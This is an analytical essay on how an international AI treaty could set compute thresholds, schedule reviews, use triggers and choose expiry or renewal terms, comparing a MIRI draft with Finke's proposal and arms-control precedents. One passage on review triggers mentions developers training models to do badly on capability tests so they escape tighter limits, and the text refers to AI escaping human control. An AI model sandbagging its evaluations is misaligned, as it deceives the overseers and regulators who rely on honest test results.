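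The method gets harder to use as the arsenals shrink. Once both states are down to 300 warheads, a lead of 60 might be dangerous, and B could nearly reach that with the 50 it can hide. More frequent assessments wouldn't help, since the inspectors would miss those 50 every time. The states would need better inspections before they could make further cuts.

The notice rule protects A from a surprise. If B announces in January that it will raise its cap to 1,200, A can announce the same increase that week. Neither may exceed 1,000 until the following January, and if they build at the same speed, neither gets ahead. But both may end up with 1,200. B only has to wait a year to raise its limit, whereas New START would have required A's consent.

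A third state complicates the choice of notice period. Twelve months gives A time to respond to B, but it also holds both back if an outsider starts building quickly. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A longer period could let an outsider catch up while the members waited. The danger from B and the danger from an outsider call for different periods, so the parties might need a faster exception for outside threats, and would then have to agree on what counts as such a threat.

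States could also start by declaring a cap higher than the number of warheads they hold. If B had 1,000 warheads but declared a cap of 1,300, it could lower the cap by 100 three times without giving up a single warhead. Climate pledges have a similar weakness. The IEA finds that most emerging and developing economies promise cuts measured against a forecast of faster growth, so their energy emissions could still rise. Nigeria recently replaced such a target with an absolute one, a cut of 32.2 per cent from its 2018 level by 2035. A and B could avoid the problem by starting from the number of warheads the inspectors count.

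Some disputes would still require negotiation. If B fielded a rocket-launched glider like the one that fell outside the thirty states' missile treaty, the inspectors could report it, but B would have no duty to count it or to declare a cap on gliders. The two states would also have to agree to give the inspectors access, and either could later refuse it, as Russia did under New START.

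## How often would an AI treaty need to be reviewed?

In the example of two states with declared caps, the safe gap between inspections depended on how many warheads a rival could build in the meantime. The safe gap between reviews of a treaty limiting AI training similarly depends on how quickly developers learn to get better results from the same computing power. Suppose better training methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, a rate in line with published estimates. In under eight months, developers could achieve within a fixed limit what had previously required twice as much computing. That is less time than the ten months New START took to enter into force after it was signed. If the treaty also slowed research into better methods, the same limit might remain effective for years.

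### How much changes between reviews

METR, an American nonprofit, tests AI models on tasks that people have also attempted. It uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original data showed the best models' horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic both put the recent doubling time at about four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts it at 3.6 months.

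| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In three years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold | 380-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1,024-fold | about 104,000-fold |

According to the same report, the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that length doubled every seven months, models would handle tasks of about eight months by a review three years later. If it doubled every four months, they would handle tasks of about ten years of full-time work by then, and of more than 600 years by a review after five years. Nobody could test a task that long, which is a good reason not to take the longer extrapolations literally.

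The measurements behind these figures are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

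For a treaty's timetable, a small error in the doubling time matters more than a large error in today's horizon. If the doubling time is four months, misjudging today's horizon by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by about five months. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time changes the projected growth over three years from 512-fold to anywhere between 290-fold and 1,024-fold.

Equal proportional increases in an AI model's time horizon aren't equally difficult, either. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

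A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations and concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on work inside the company. In that data, the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

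The pace of AI progress may also change after the parties set their timetable. METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. At the faster rate, a three-year review interval would cover as much progress as almost six years at the earlier pace.

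That estimate has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 and covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Outsiders can't examine it properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

All these trends describe companies that no treaty restrains. If a treaty worked, its members' horizons would grow more slowly or stop growing. The figures would still apply to countries outside the treaty and to the months between signature and entry into force.

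### A fixed threshold weakens by itself

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

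If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a legal training run in the treaty's third year could match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signature, 27 times the legal limit. MIRI's *Summary* identifies GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the ban's original effect, the parties would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

In a little over four years, the ban's threshold would fall to 10²² FLOP, where monitoring now begins. Lowering it further would no longer be enough, because the draft lets people keep up to sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and those chips could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. Inspectors would have to start visiting sites of that size, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

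Partly for this reason, the draft also restricts research that makes training more efficient. Nobody knows how well such a ban would work, and the need for reviews depends heavily on the answer.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until half the compute is enough | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 50 per cent | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 20 per cent | 3.8 years | 12.6 years |

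If improvement fell to 20 per cent a year, a review every three years would be enough for parties willing to let the threshold lose up to half its strength. Reviews that far apart would come much too late if improvement were threefold a year. Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may continue despite the ban. They also warn that a new way of prompting an old model could make it much more capable without further training, which no limit on training compute would prevent.

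### Who changes the numbers?

The draft treaty has no end date and schedules a review conference every three years. According to its commentary, AI is prone to rapid shifts and the interval "may need to be further shortened". But the conference is the slowest of several ways to update the treaty, and updates to the thresholds don't depend on it.

A technical body would test models trained within the limits, partly to find out whether the thresholds need revising. It could then change the thresholds, subject to a veto by any member of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could immediately change a threshold, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either country could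 block approval.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty against short-term pressure to relax its limits. It does protect against proposals to raise the threshold. But a fixed threshold weakens by itself, so a government that wants looser limits only has to veto each reduction. The commentary also cites the reviews of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties as a way to strengthen agreements that are hard to amend, though those reviews produced mostly political promises.

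An earlier draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides power differently. Its revision rules are in Article XIV.

| | Earlier draft | MIRI draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a threshold | The technical secretariat, with a majority vote of the Executive Council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Proposing an amendment | Any party, with support from a third of the parties to consider it | The Executive Council; other parties can only recommend |
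| Adopting an amendment | Every party accepts it, or the council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days | Consensus of the Executive Council |
| Review conference | Every three years, in Geneva | Every three years |

The earlier draft makes the numbers easier to change and the articles harder to change. No single government could stop a council majority from lowering a threshold that was too high, but any party could block an amendment to the articles. The 90-day rule resembles the one for the chemical weapons schedules, except that an objection would defeat the proposal instead of sending it to the annual conference.

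Under the later draft, the United States and China could rewrite the treaty as soon as they agreed, without waiting for anyone else to ratify. This would save a lot of time, but it would also bind other countries to changes they had no vote on. A government asked to put its AI chips under inspection might not join on those terms.

### Review clauses in existing AI instruments

Existing instruments on AI have weaker review arrangements than either draft, and none of them limits how much compute a country may use.

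| Instrument | What is scheduled | Who can change the rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | A yearly check of the lists of banned and high-risk uses; a full review by August 2029 and every four years after that | The European Commission proposes; the European Parliament and member governments decide | In force since August 2024; amended in July 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights | A conference whenever necessary, or at the request of a majority of parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers | All parties must accept an amendment | Opened for signature in September 2024; needs five ratifications to take effect |
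| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A yearly meeting, informed by a scientific panel's report | Nobody; the dialogue has no binding rules | Created in August 2025, with meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| US–China dialogue on advanced AI | Meetings by agreement | The two governments, if they ever agree on rules | Announced in September 2026, with another exchange due by November |

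The EU act comes closest to the treaty drafts because it has a compute threshold. Under the act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. The Commission can change that figure to reflect better algorithms or hardware. Its decision takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period either can extend by three more. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model at any time. That alert can lead to action on the model but doesn't start a review of the act.

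The Commission proposed the EU's first major revision of the act in November 2025, and the revision had little to do with Article 112. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most duties on high-risk systems were due to apply, and postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU took only eight months to change a law that binds 27 countries, but its institutions have standing procedures for making law together, which treaty parties usually lack.

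The other three instruments are less useful as models. A majority can call the Council of Europe conference, but a single party can block an amendment. The UN dialogue covers only civilian uses of AI. The United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents along with their dialogue. It would let an incident prompt talks but wouldn't oblige either country to change anything.

### A calendar, a trigger or both?

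A *triggered review* begins when something happens, such as a model trained under the threshold reaching an agreed test score.

| Design | Who could start a review | How someone could game it | Delay before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Nobody has to | Adopt a risky new method just after one review; stall the next | Up to the whole interval |
| Measured trigger | The technical body, or a party that disputes its results | Make models score badly; withhold data; argue about the test | A few weeks, if the test works |
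| Both | Either of these, or the date itself | The same methods, but a missed trigger causes a delay only until the next date | Whichever comes first |

A review trigger can fail if it relies on a poor measure of AI progress. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and published its own figures. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this but notes that the measure covers only the first stage of training and that differences in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same despite being almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A treaty that used perplexity as its trigger might not have been reviewed in that time.

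Time horizons would have shown that progress, but they are becoming expensive to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Timing two specialists on every task would require at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons doubled every four months, a comparable set a year later would need tasks of 256 hours. Timing them would cost eight times as much, and a single task would take each specialist more than six weeks.

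Developers would also have a reason to influence the result. A company that expects a high score to bring tighter limits could train its model to do badly on the test, or keep its best methods out of the models it submits. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could see the code and data for monitored runs, which would make this harder. METR had no such right at Anthropic, and Mother Jones notes that access for groups like METR depends on company policy.

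It is also hard to decide who should be able to trigger a review. If the Executive Council had to agree, the country with the most to lose could block it. If any party could demand one, a government might use it to reopen limits it disliked, although no party has used that right under the Antarctic Treaty in 35 years. A technical director would be better placed to judge the evidence, but in the MIRI draft the council appoints the director, and a director who wants another term may hesitate to announce results that either country dislikes.

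Even a prompt trigger only convenes a meeting. The special session on chemical attacks in Syria opened four weeks after it was requested, which is about as fast as a large treaty organisation has managed. Ratifying a change would add another ten months if the parties took as long as New START's two parties did. In those ten months, an outsider's time horizon would grow almost sixfold if it doubled every four months. A compute threshold would keep only 40 per cent of its strength if algorithms became three times as efficient each year.

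Negotiators could save most of that time by agreeing on the response in advance. The treaty might provide that a certain test result cuts the threshold to a third unless the council votes to stop it. It could also include a yearly reduction that applies unless the technical body finds that algorithms have stopped improving. Either rule would make it harder for a reluctant government to block every change. It might also make that government less willing to sign, and a mistaken formula could ban harmless work until the members agreed to correct it.

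The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines scheduled reviews with special sessions on request. In an AI treaty, scheduled reviews would mainly be a backup in case the trigger for unscheduled ones failed.

### The case against frequent reviews

Frequent reviews can keep a treaty in permanent negotiation. The yearly meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention gave Russia a regular opportunity to block discussion. If governments could renegotiate an AI treaty's limits every six months, they might save their concessions for the next round. Companies would have little reason to adapt to limits they expected to change.

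The parties would also have less time to learn about a rule's effects. Suppose they lowered a threshold in January and met again in July. The technical body might still be testing models trained under the old limit, and delegates would be judging a rule whose effects nobody had seen. Koremenos's point about noise applies, since renegotiation is worth little when the parties can't tell what their agreement has done.

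Haste can produce bad rules, too. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added software for breaking into computer networks to their list. *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (Nelson, 2022) explains that the wording was broad enough to cover tools that companies use to find and repair security flaws. Companies protested, and the US government had to seek new terms.

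But Nelson sees slow updating as the greater danger. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test to control exports, failed to keep up with new technology with both civilian and military uses. It modernised its list of controlled goods only in the early 1990s, after Iran had exploited the gaps.

Each review would also invite pressure to loosen the limits. Companies that could earn billions from a larger training run would lobby before every meeting, and governments would worry about rivals outside the treaty. The EU's postponement shows that such pressure can arise without a scheduled review, so holding reviews less often would give only limited protection.

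These objections apply more to reopening a treaty's articles than to adjusting a numerical threshold. A technical body could revise the threshold every few months under rules agreed in advance, while the parties left the articles on inspections, voting and withdrawal unchanged for three years or more. Governments would then have less to bargain over at each update. The updates still wouldn't be routine, because the threshold determines which models a country may build, and governments would probably fight over it harder than over anything else in the treaty.

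## Would an expiry date keep an AI treaty current or end it?

A technical body may keep an AI treaty's compute threshold current by adjusting it every few months, but negotiators still have to decide how long the treaty should last. Finke proposes that the treaty end after five years unless its parties agree on how to continue. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and a state must give up most of its AI chips before leaving.

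### Two sets of terms

In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China immediately cap training and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap within five years. The conditions must address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accept the conditions, the agreement moves into a new phase in which the cap can rise. If they don't, they can agree to extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

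| | Finke | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Who decides when to loosen the limits | The parties, on a proposal from the new organisation | The Executive Council (at first the United States and China), by consensus |
| Notice of withdrawal | Four months, citing extraordinary events | Twelve months, citing extraordinary events |
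| Duties on leaving | None specified | Hand over or permanently disable large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips |

Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must spend its notice period helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. A government that wanted to race would have little reason to leave legally, since it would lose the hardware it needed. It would be more likely to cheat or break the treaty openly. The other parties could then respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its facilities.

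The dismantling duties would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. A departing state may move its chips only to places the Executive Council approves, and the council decides by consensus. Either country could apparently block every proposed destination for its own chips while it remained on the council.

The two notice periods reflect different expectations about outsiders. Finke wants members to be able to respond quickly to an outsider, and he would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up. In a post on non-member countries, MIRI expects its coalition to deny those countries the chips they would need, because a few American, Taiwanese, Dutch and Korean companies control the main steps in chipmaking. If the coalition could keep chips from outsiders, its members would have less need for a quick exit.

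### Finke's four criteria

Finke compares possible conditions for loosening or ending an agreement by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. *Accuracy*: the condition reflects the real level of danger, even if companies try to satisfy its wording and other groups try to keep the limits in place for good.
2. *Preservation of sovereignty*: a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out. Without one, it is more likely to break the agreement.
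3. *Verifiability*: the parties can tell beyond dispute whether the condition holds.
4. *Precedent*: earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Five of his seven sets of ratings are relevant here:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
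| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparing for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions left to a later decision | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A time limit does poorly on the criterion Finke considers most important, because five years can pass without anyone making AI safer. He still recommends a time limit as a stopgap while the new organisation works out something better.

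Finke's ratings don't clearly favour a time limit over having no condition, the option closest to the MIRI draft. He doesn't assign weights to his criteria, but if low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3 points, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, both options score 19. A condition based on progress in preparing for advanced AI scores 23. More weight on accuracy would favour having no condition, and more weight on sovereignty would favour the time limit.

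But conditions based on progress are hard to write. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early.

### What a date could achieve

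An end date might persuade governments to sign sooner. In Koremenos's model, states accept a gamble for a limited term that they would refuse permanently, and both leading AI powers have reason to see a limit on training as a gamble. In September 2026 President Trump claimed that the United States led China by "at least a year" and said it would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Finke assumes a lead of about seven months. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

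A permanent limit would require the United States to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the disadvantages of their plan. China would have to abandon a race it thinks it may win. A five-year limit would be a smaller sacrifice for both, but neither government is close to accepting a limit of any length. In November they agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how this would work.

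An expiry date would also remove bad limits that one party wanted to keep. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose main thresholds for regulating AI training range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The proposals attach different rules to these thresholds, but negotiators could still easily choose a poor one. They could correct it without an expiry date, since the review cites proposals to revise thresholds every year or even "every couple of months". An expiry date would be more useful for correcting mistakes in the articles, such as a bad voting rule, which a technical body has no power to change.

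Finally, an expiry date forces governments to decide. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put off a decision on verification for twenty years, and the treaty stayed in force. Under Finke's plan, governments that rejected every proposed condition would also lose the limits. This puts pressure only on governments that want to keep the limits.

### Preparing for the last day

Finke warns that AI developers who are confident the parties won't renew the agreement can use the remaining time to prepare for faster development. A cap on training doesn't prevent a company from buying chips, securing electricity, collecting data or designing the model it will train on the first day after expiry. The parties might have to restrict such preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The expiry date would also give opponents of renewal a common occasion to lobby.

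Governments could prepare as well, and the one that would lose least from a lapse could demand concessions in return for renewing. Suppose a treaty is worth 50 a year to each of two states, one leading and one trailing. If it lapsed, the leader would get 40 and the trailing state 10, so renewal would create a joint gain of 50. If they split that gain equally, the leader would get 65 and the trailing state 35. The leader would gain 15 a year only because the treaty was about to expire.

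The leader could make a similar threat under a permanent treaty by announcing that it might withdraw. But the threat would be less believable, because withdrawing would require the leader to name extraordinary events and, under the MIRI draft, to give up its chips.

### Working backwards from the end

An approaching end date can weaken compliance long before it arrives. Suppose two states are certain that their treaty will end after five years. Each gains 10 a year if both comply and 0 in an open race. If one secretly races while the other complies, the cheater gains 15 that year and the other loses 5. The cheating becomes known after a year, and the treaty collapses.

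In year five, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 15 instead of 10 if the other complies, and 0 instead of −5 if the other races, so both race. In year four, a state might comply to protect its gains in year five, but there will be none because both will race then anyway. Both therefore race in year four too. The same reasoning applies to years three, two and one, so the treaty fails in year one. Game theorists call this method *backward induction*.

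The argument depends on the treaty being certain to end. If the parties may renew it, a state that cheats in year five also risks losing the terms that would have followed. A full term is worth 50 to each state. If the chance of renewal at each date is *r*, all future terms together are worth 50*r*/(1 − *r*) on average, ignoring any preference for earlier gains. A state is better off complying in year five if that value exceeds the extra gain from cheating.

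| Extra gain from one year of cheating | The same gain in years of mutual restraint | Chance of renewal above which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Half a year | 9% |
| 50 | 5 years | 50% |
| 200 | 20 years | 80% |
| 450 | 45 years | 90% |

When the temptation to break a treaty is ordinary, even a small chance of renewal is enough to stop the unravelling. This may help explain why Russia and the United States seem to have stayed at or near New START's caps until it lapsed. AI could create a much larger temptation. Scher and colleagues suggest that anyone who built and could control a superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power. A government that believed this might think a head start was worth more than twenty years of restraint.

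An expiry date weakens compliance most when the parties already doubt that they will renew, and makes little difference when renewal is likely. At an 80 per cent chance of renewal, the future gains that a cheater would lose fall from 240 in the first year of a term to 200 in the last. At a 20 per cent chance, they fall from 52.5 to 12.5.

Fast detection also weakens the argument. If inspectors discovered a forbidden training run within two weeks, the cheater would gain much less than a year's head start. Backward induction can also fail if governments think winning the race would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues describe a race to superintelligence as "lose-lose". If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 15, a state that expected the other to comply would comply even in year five. But it would still race if it expected the other to race, and each would need good inspections to be confident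 that the other was complying.

### The odds of repeated renewal

If a treaty expires every five years and has an 80 per cent chance of renewal each time, it needs four renewals to last beyond twenty years. Its chance of getting them all is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 per cent. This is equivalent to a yearly exit risk of about 4.4 per cent, because a treaty with a 95.6 per cent chance of surviving each year has an 80 per cent chance of surviving five.

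| Chance of renewal at each date | Length of each term | Equivalent yearly exit risk | Chance of lasting beyond 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 years | 9.7% | 13% |
| 80% | 5 years | 4.4% | 41% |
| 90% | 5 years | 2.1% | 66% |
| 95% | 5 years | 1.0% | 81% |
| 80% | 2 years | 10.6% | 11% |
| 80% | 10 years | 2.2% | 64% |

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they are calculated as if each renewal were independent. Suppose the parties are equally likely to have good relations, with a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time, or bad relations, with a 65 per cent chance. The first renewal still has an 80 per cent chance, but the treaty's chance of lasting beyond twenty years rises to 50 per cent, because parties that have renewed once are more likely to be on good terms.

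A high chance of renewal may be hard to achieve if every party has a veto. Finke would prefer all signatories to agree on the relaxation conditions. NATO's 32 members and China would make 33 governments. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of all agreeing would be 72 per cent. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide if unanimity seemed too unlikely.

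His plan also gives the parties a second chance. Suppose they have a 60 per cent chance of agreeing on conditions within five years. If they fail, they have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to the two-year extension, and then a 30 per cent chance of settling the conditions before the extension runs out. On these assumptions, the agreement has about a 70 per cent chance of reaching its next phase.

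A permanent treaty can also end, through withdrawal. If the United States and China each had a 2.2 per cent chance of leaving in any given year, and either departure ended the treaty, the yearly risk would again be about 4.4 per cent. The permanent treaty is more durable only if governments are less likely to leave than to refuse renewal. That seems plausible, since openly leaving a treaty attracts more blame than declining to renew it.

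The time it takes to negotiate a treaty matters as well. Over twenty years, a treaty with five-year terms and an 80 per cent chance of renewal would be in force for an average of 14.8 years. A permanent treaty with a 2 per cent risk of exit each year would average 16.6 years, but only 14.5 if it took three years longer to negotiate. Signing sooner could therefore offset a considerably higher risk that the treaty ends, provided that a year without limits does the same harm whenever it occurs.

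### Why one lapse could be worse than in arms control

A year without limits on AI might do more harm after a treaty lapses than before it began. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after five years a given amount of computing would achieve what had once required 243 times as much. The treaty's cap on training runs would have held back the largest ones during those years, but when it expired developers could immediately use the better methods on all their chips. If the treaty also restricted research and kept the improvement to 20 per cent a year, the gain over five years would be only about 2.5 times.

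After a treaty ends, nuclear arsenals mostly grow more slowly than AI development could resume, since adding warheads to land-based missiles takes years and AI developers would already have their chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft has this weakness, since it lets countries keep monitored chips to run existing models. If countries instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a state that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild.

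The effects of a lapse could also be harder to reverse. Two governments that regret adding warheads can remove them under a new treaty. Once a company has trained a dangerous AI model, a limit on training no longer contains it. Governments would have to control who runs the model, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. People may also have copied the model already. MIRI also warns that if one state rushes to build superintelligence and the others aren't sure they can stop it, they may abandon the agreement and join the race.

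Suppose a treaty has five-year terms and one lapse in ten leads to an irreversible disaster. With an 80 per cent chance of renewal at each date, the chance of a lapse by year twenty is 59 per cent, so the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, the parties would need more than a 97 per cent chance of renewal every time. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. Governments might restore the limits before anyone finished a large training run, or safety research might have made the lapse harmless. A fragile treaty could also be much better than none, because without one the race would never have stopped.

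### Who gains when talks fail

What happens by default if the parties can't agree may affect their bargaining more than the length of the term does. Four possible defaults give an advantage to different parties:

| Default | Example | Who gains from deadlock | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty lapses unless the parties renew it | New START after its one extension; Finke's plan | A state that expects to win a race, and developers ready to train larger models | One refusal can end good limits along with bad ones |
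| The treaty continues unless the parties end it | The NPT since 1995; the MIRI draft | A state content with the existing rules | Outdated rules can survive indefinitely |
| Limits tighten if talks fail | A compute threshold that falls every year unless the parties agree otherwise | A state that wants stricter limits or has little AI industry to lose | States with large AI industries may refuse to sign, or may leave |
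| Limits hold while talks go on | The parallel promises made when the SALT I agreement expired in 1977 | A state that likes the current limits and can prolong the talks | The parties may disagree about whether talks are still going on |

As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models without exceeding a fixed compute threshold. Deadlock over revising the threshold can therefore favour a state that wants weaker limits, even if the treaty stays in force. Lowering the threshold every year tightens the limit only if the cuts outpace the improvement in training methods.

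The last default needs a rule for deciding when talks have ended. The treaty might keep its limits in force until twelve months after a party formally declares that talks have failed. This would prevent a sudden lapse, but it would let any party end the limits on a year's notice without citing extraordinary events.

Negotiators could set different defaults for different parts of the treaty. Inspections might continue indefinitely while the threshold fell on a schedule and any permission to exceed it expired after two years. If talks then failed, the parties would lose the permission but would still know what the others were doing with their chips. The MIRI draft already contains one small sunset clause, under which emergency changes expire after thirty days unless the council approves them. If the council deadlocks over a change that tightens a limit, the looser limit returns, which favours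 the country that wanted it.

### Does the MIRI draft need an exit plan?

Some critics of the MIRI draft would let companies keep building more capable AI as long as they can show that people remain in control of it. They object that the draft stops development without settling how it could safely resume. They also worry that its research restrictions would slow the work needed to end the halt, since researchers could learn a lot by studying more capable models.

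Defenders reply that the governing body can change the rules once researchers have credible evidence that a more powerful system would be safe. They argue that people will know much more by then than today's drafters do, so it makes little sense to fix the conditions now. The draft partly supports this reply, because the technical body can authorise training above the main threshold for activities it considers safe, including safety evaluations, unless a council member vetoes the authorisation.

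Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions for lifting the limits, but they leave the details open and do not make the conditions binding. They would look for a research field with years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI. They doubt that five years would be long enough and want the agreement to allow for a pause of decades.

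Other treaties also lack an exit plan. Finke found no specific conditions for ending the whole treaty in any of the agreements he surveyed, which range from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol. But the parties to a ban on biological weapons don't expect to need those weapons later, whereas Scher and colleagues intend the halt on superintelligence to last only until people can build it safely. The critics therefore have a stronger case against this proposal than they would against most permanent treaties.

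Like the MIRI draft, Finke's plan leaves the final conditions to people who will know more, but it allows five years to set them and lets the limits end if the parties can't agree. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in place without an agreement, and either the United States or China could keep them after the other had concluded that development was safe. A country that was behind in AI might do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

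Negotiators could adopt Finke's deadline without his expiry date. The treaty might require the technical body to propose conditions for relaxing the limits within five years, and the council to vote on them publicly. If the vote failed, the existing limits would remain in force. A government that wanted to block the proposal would at least have to explain its objections to a specific text.
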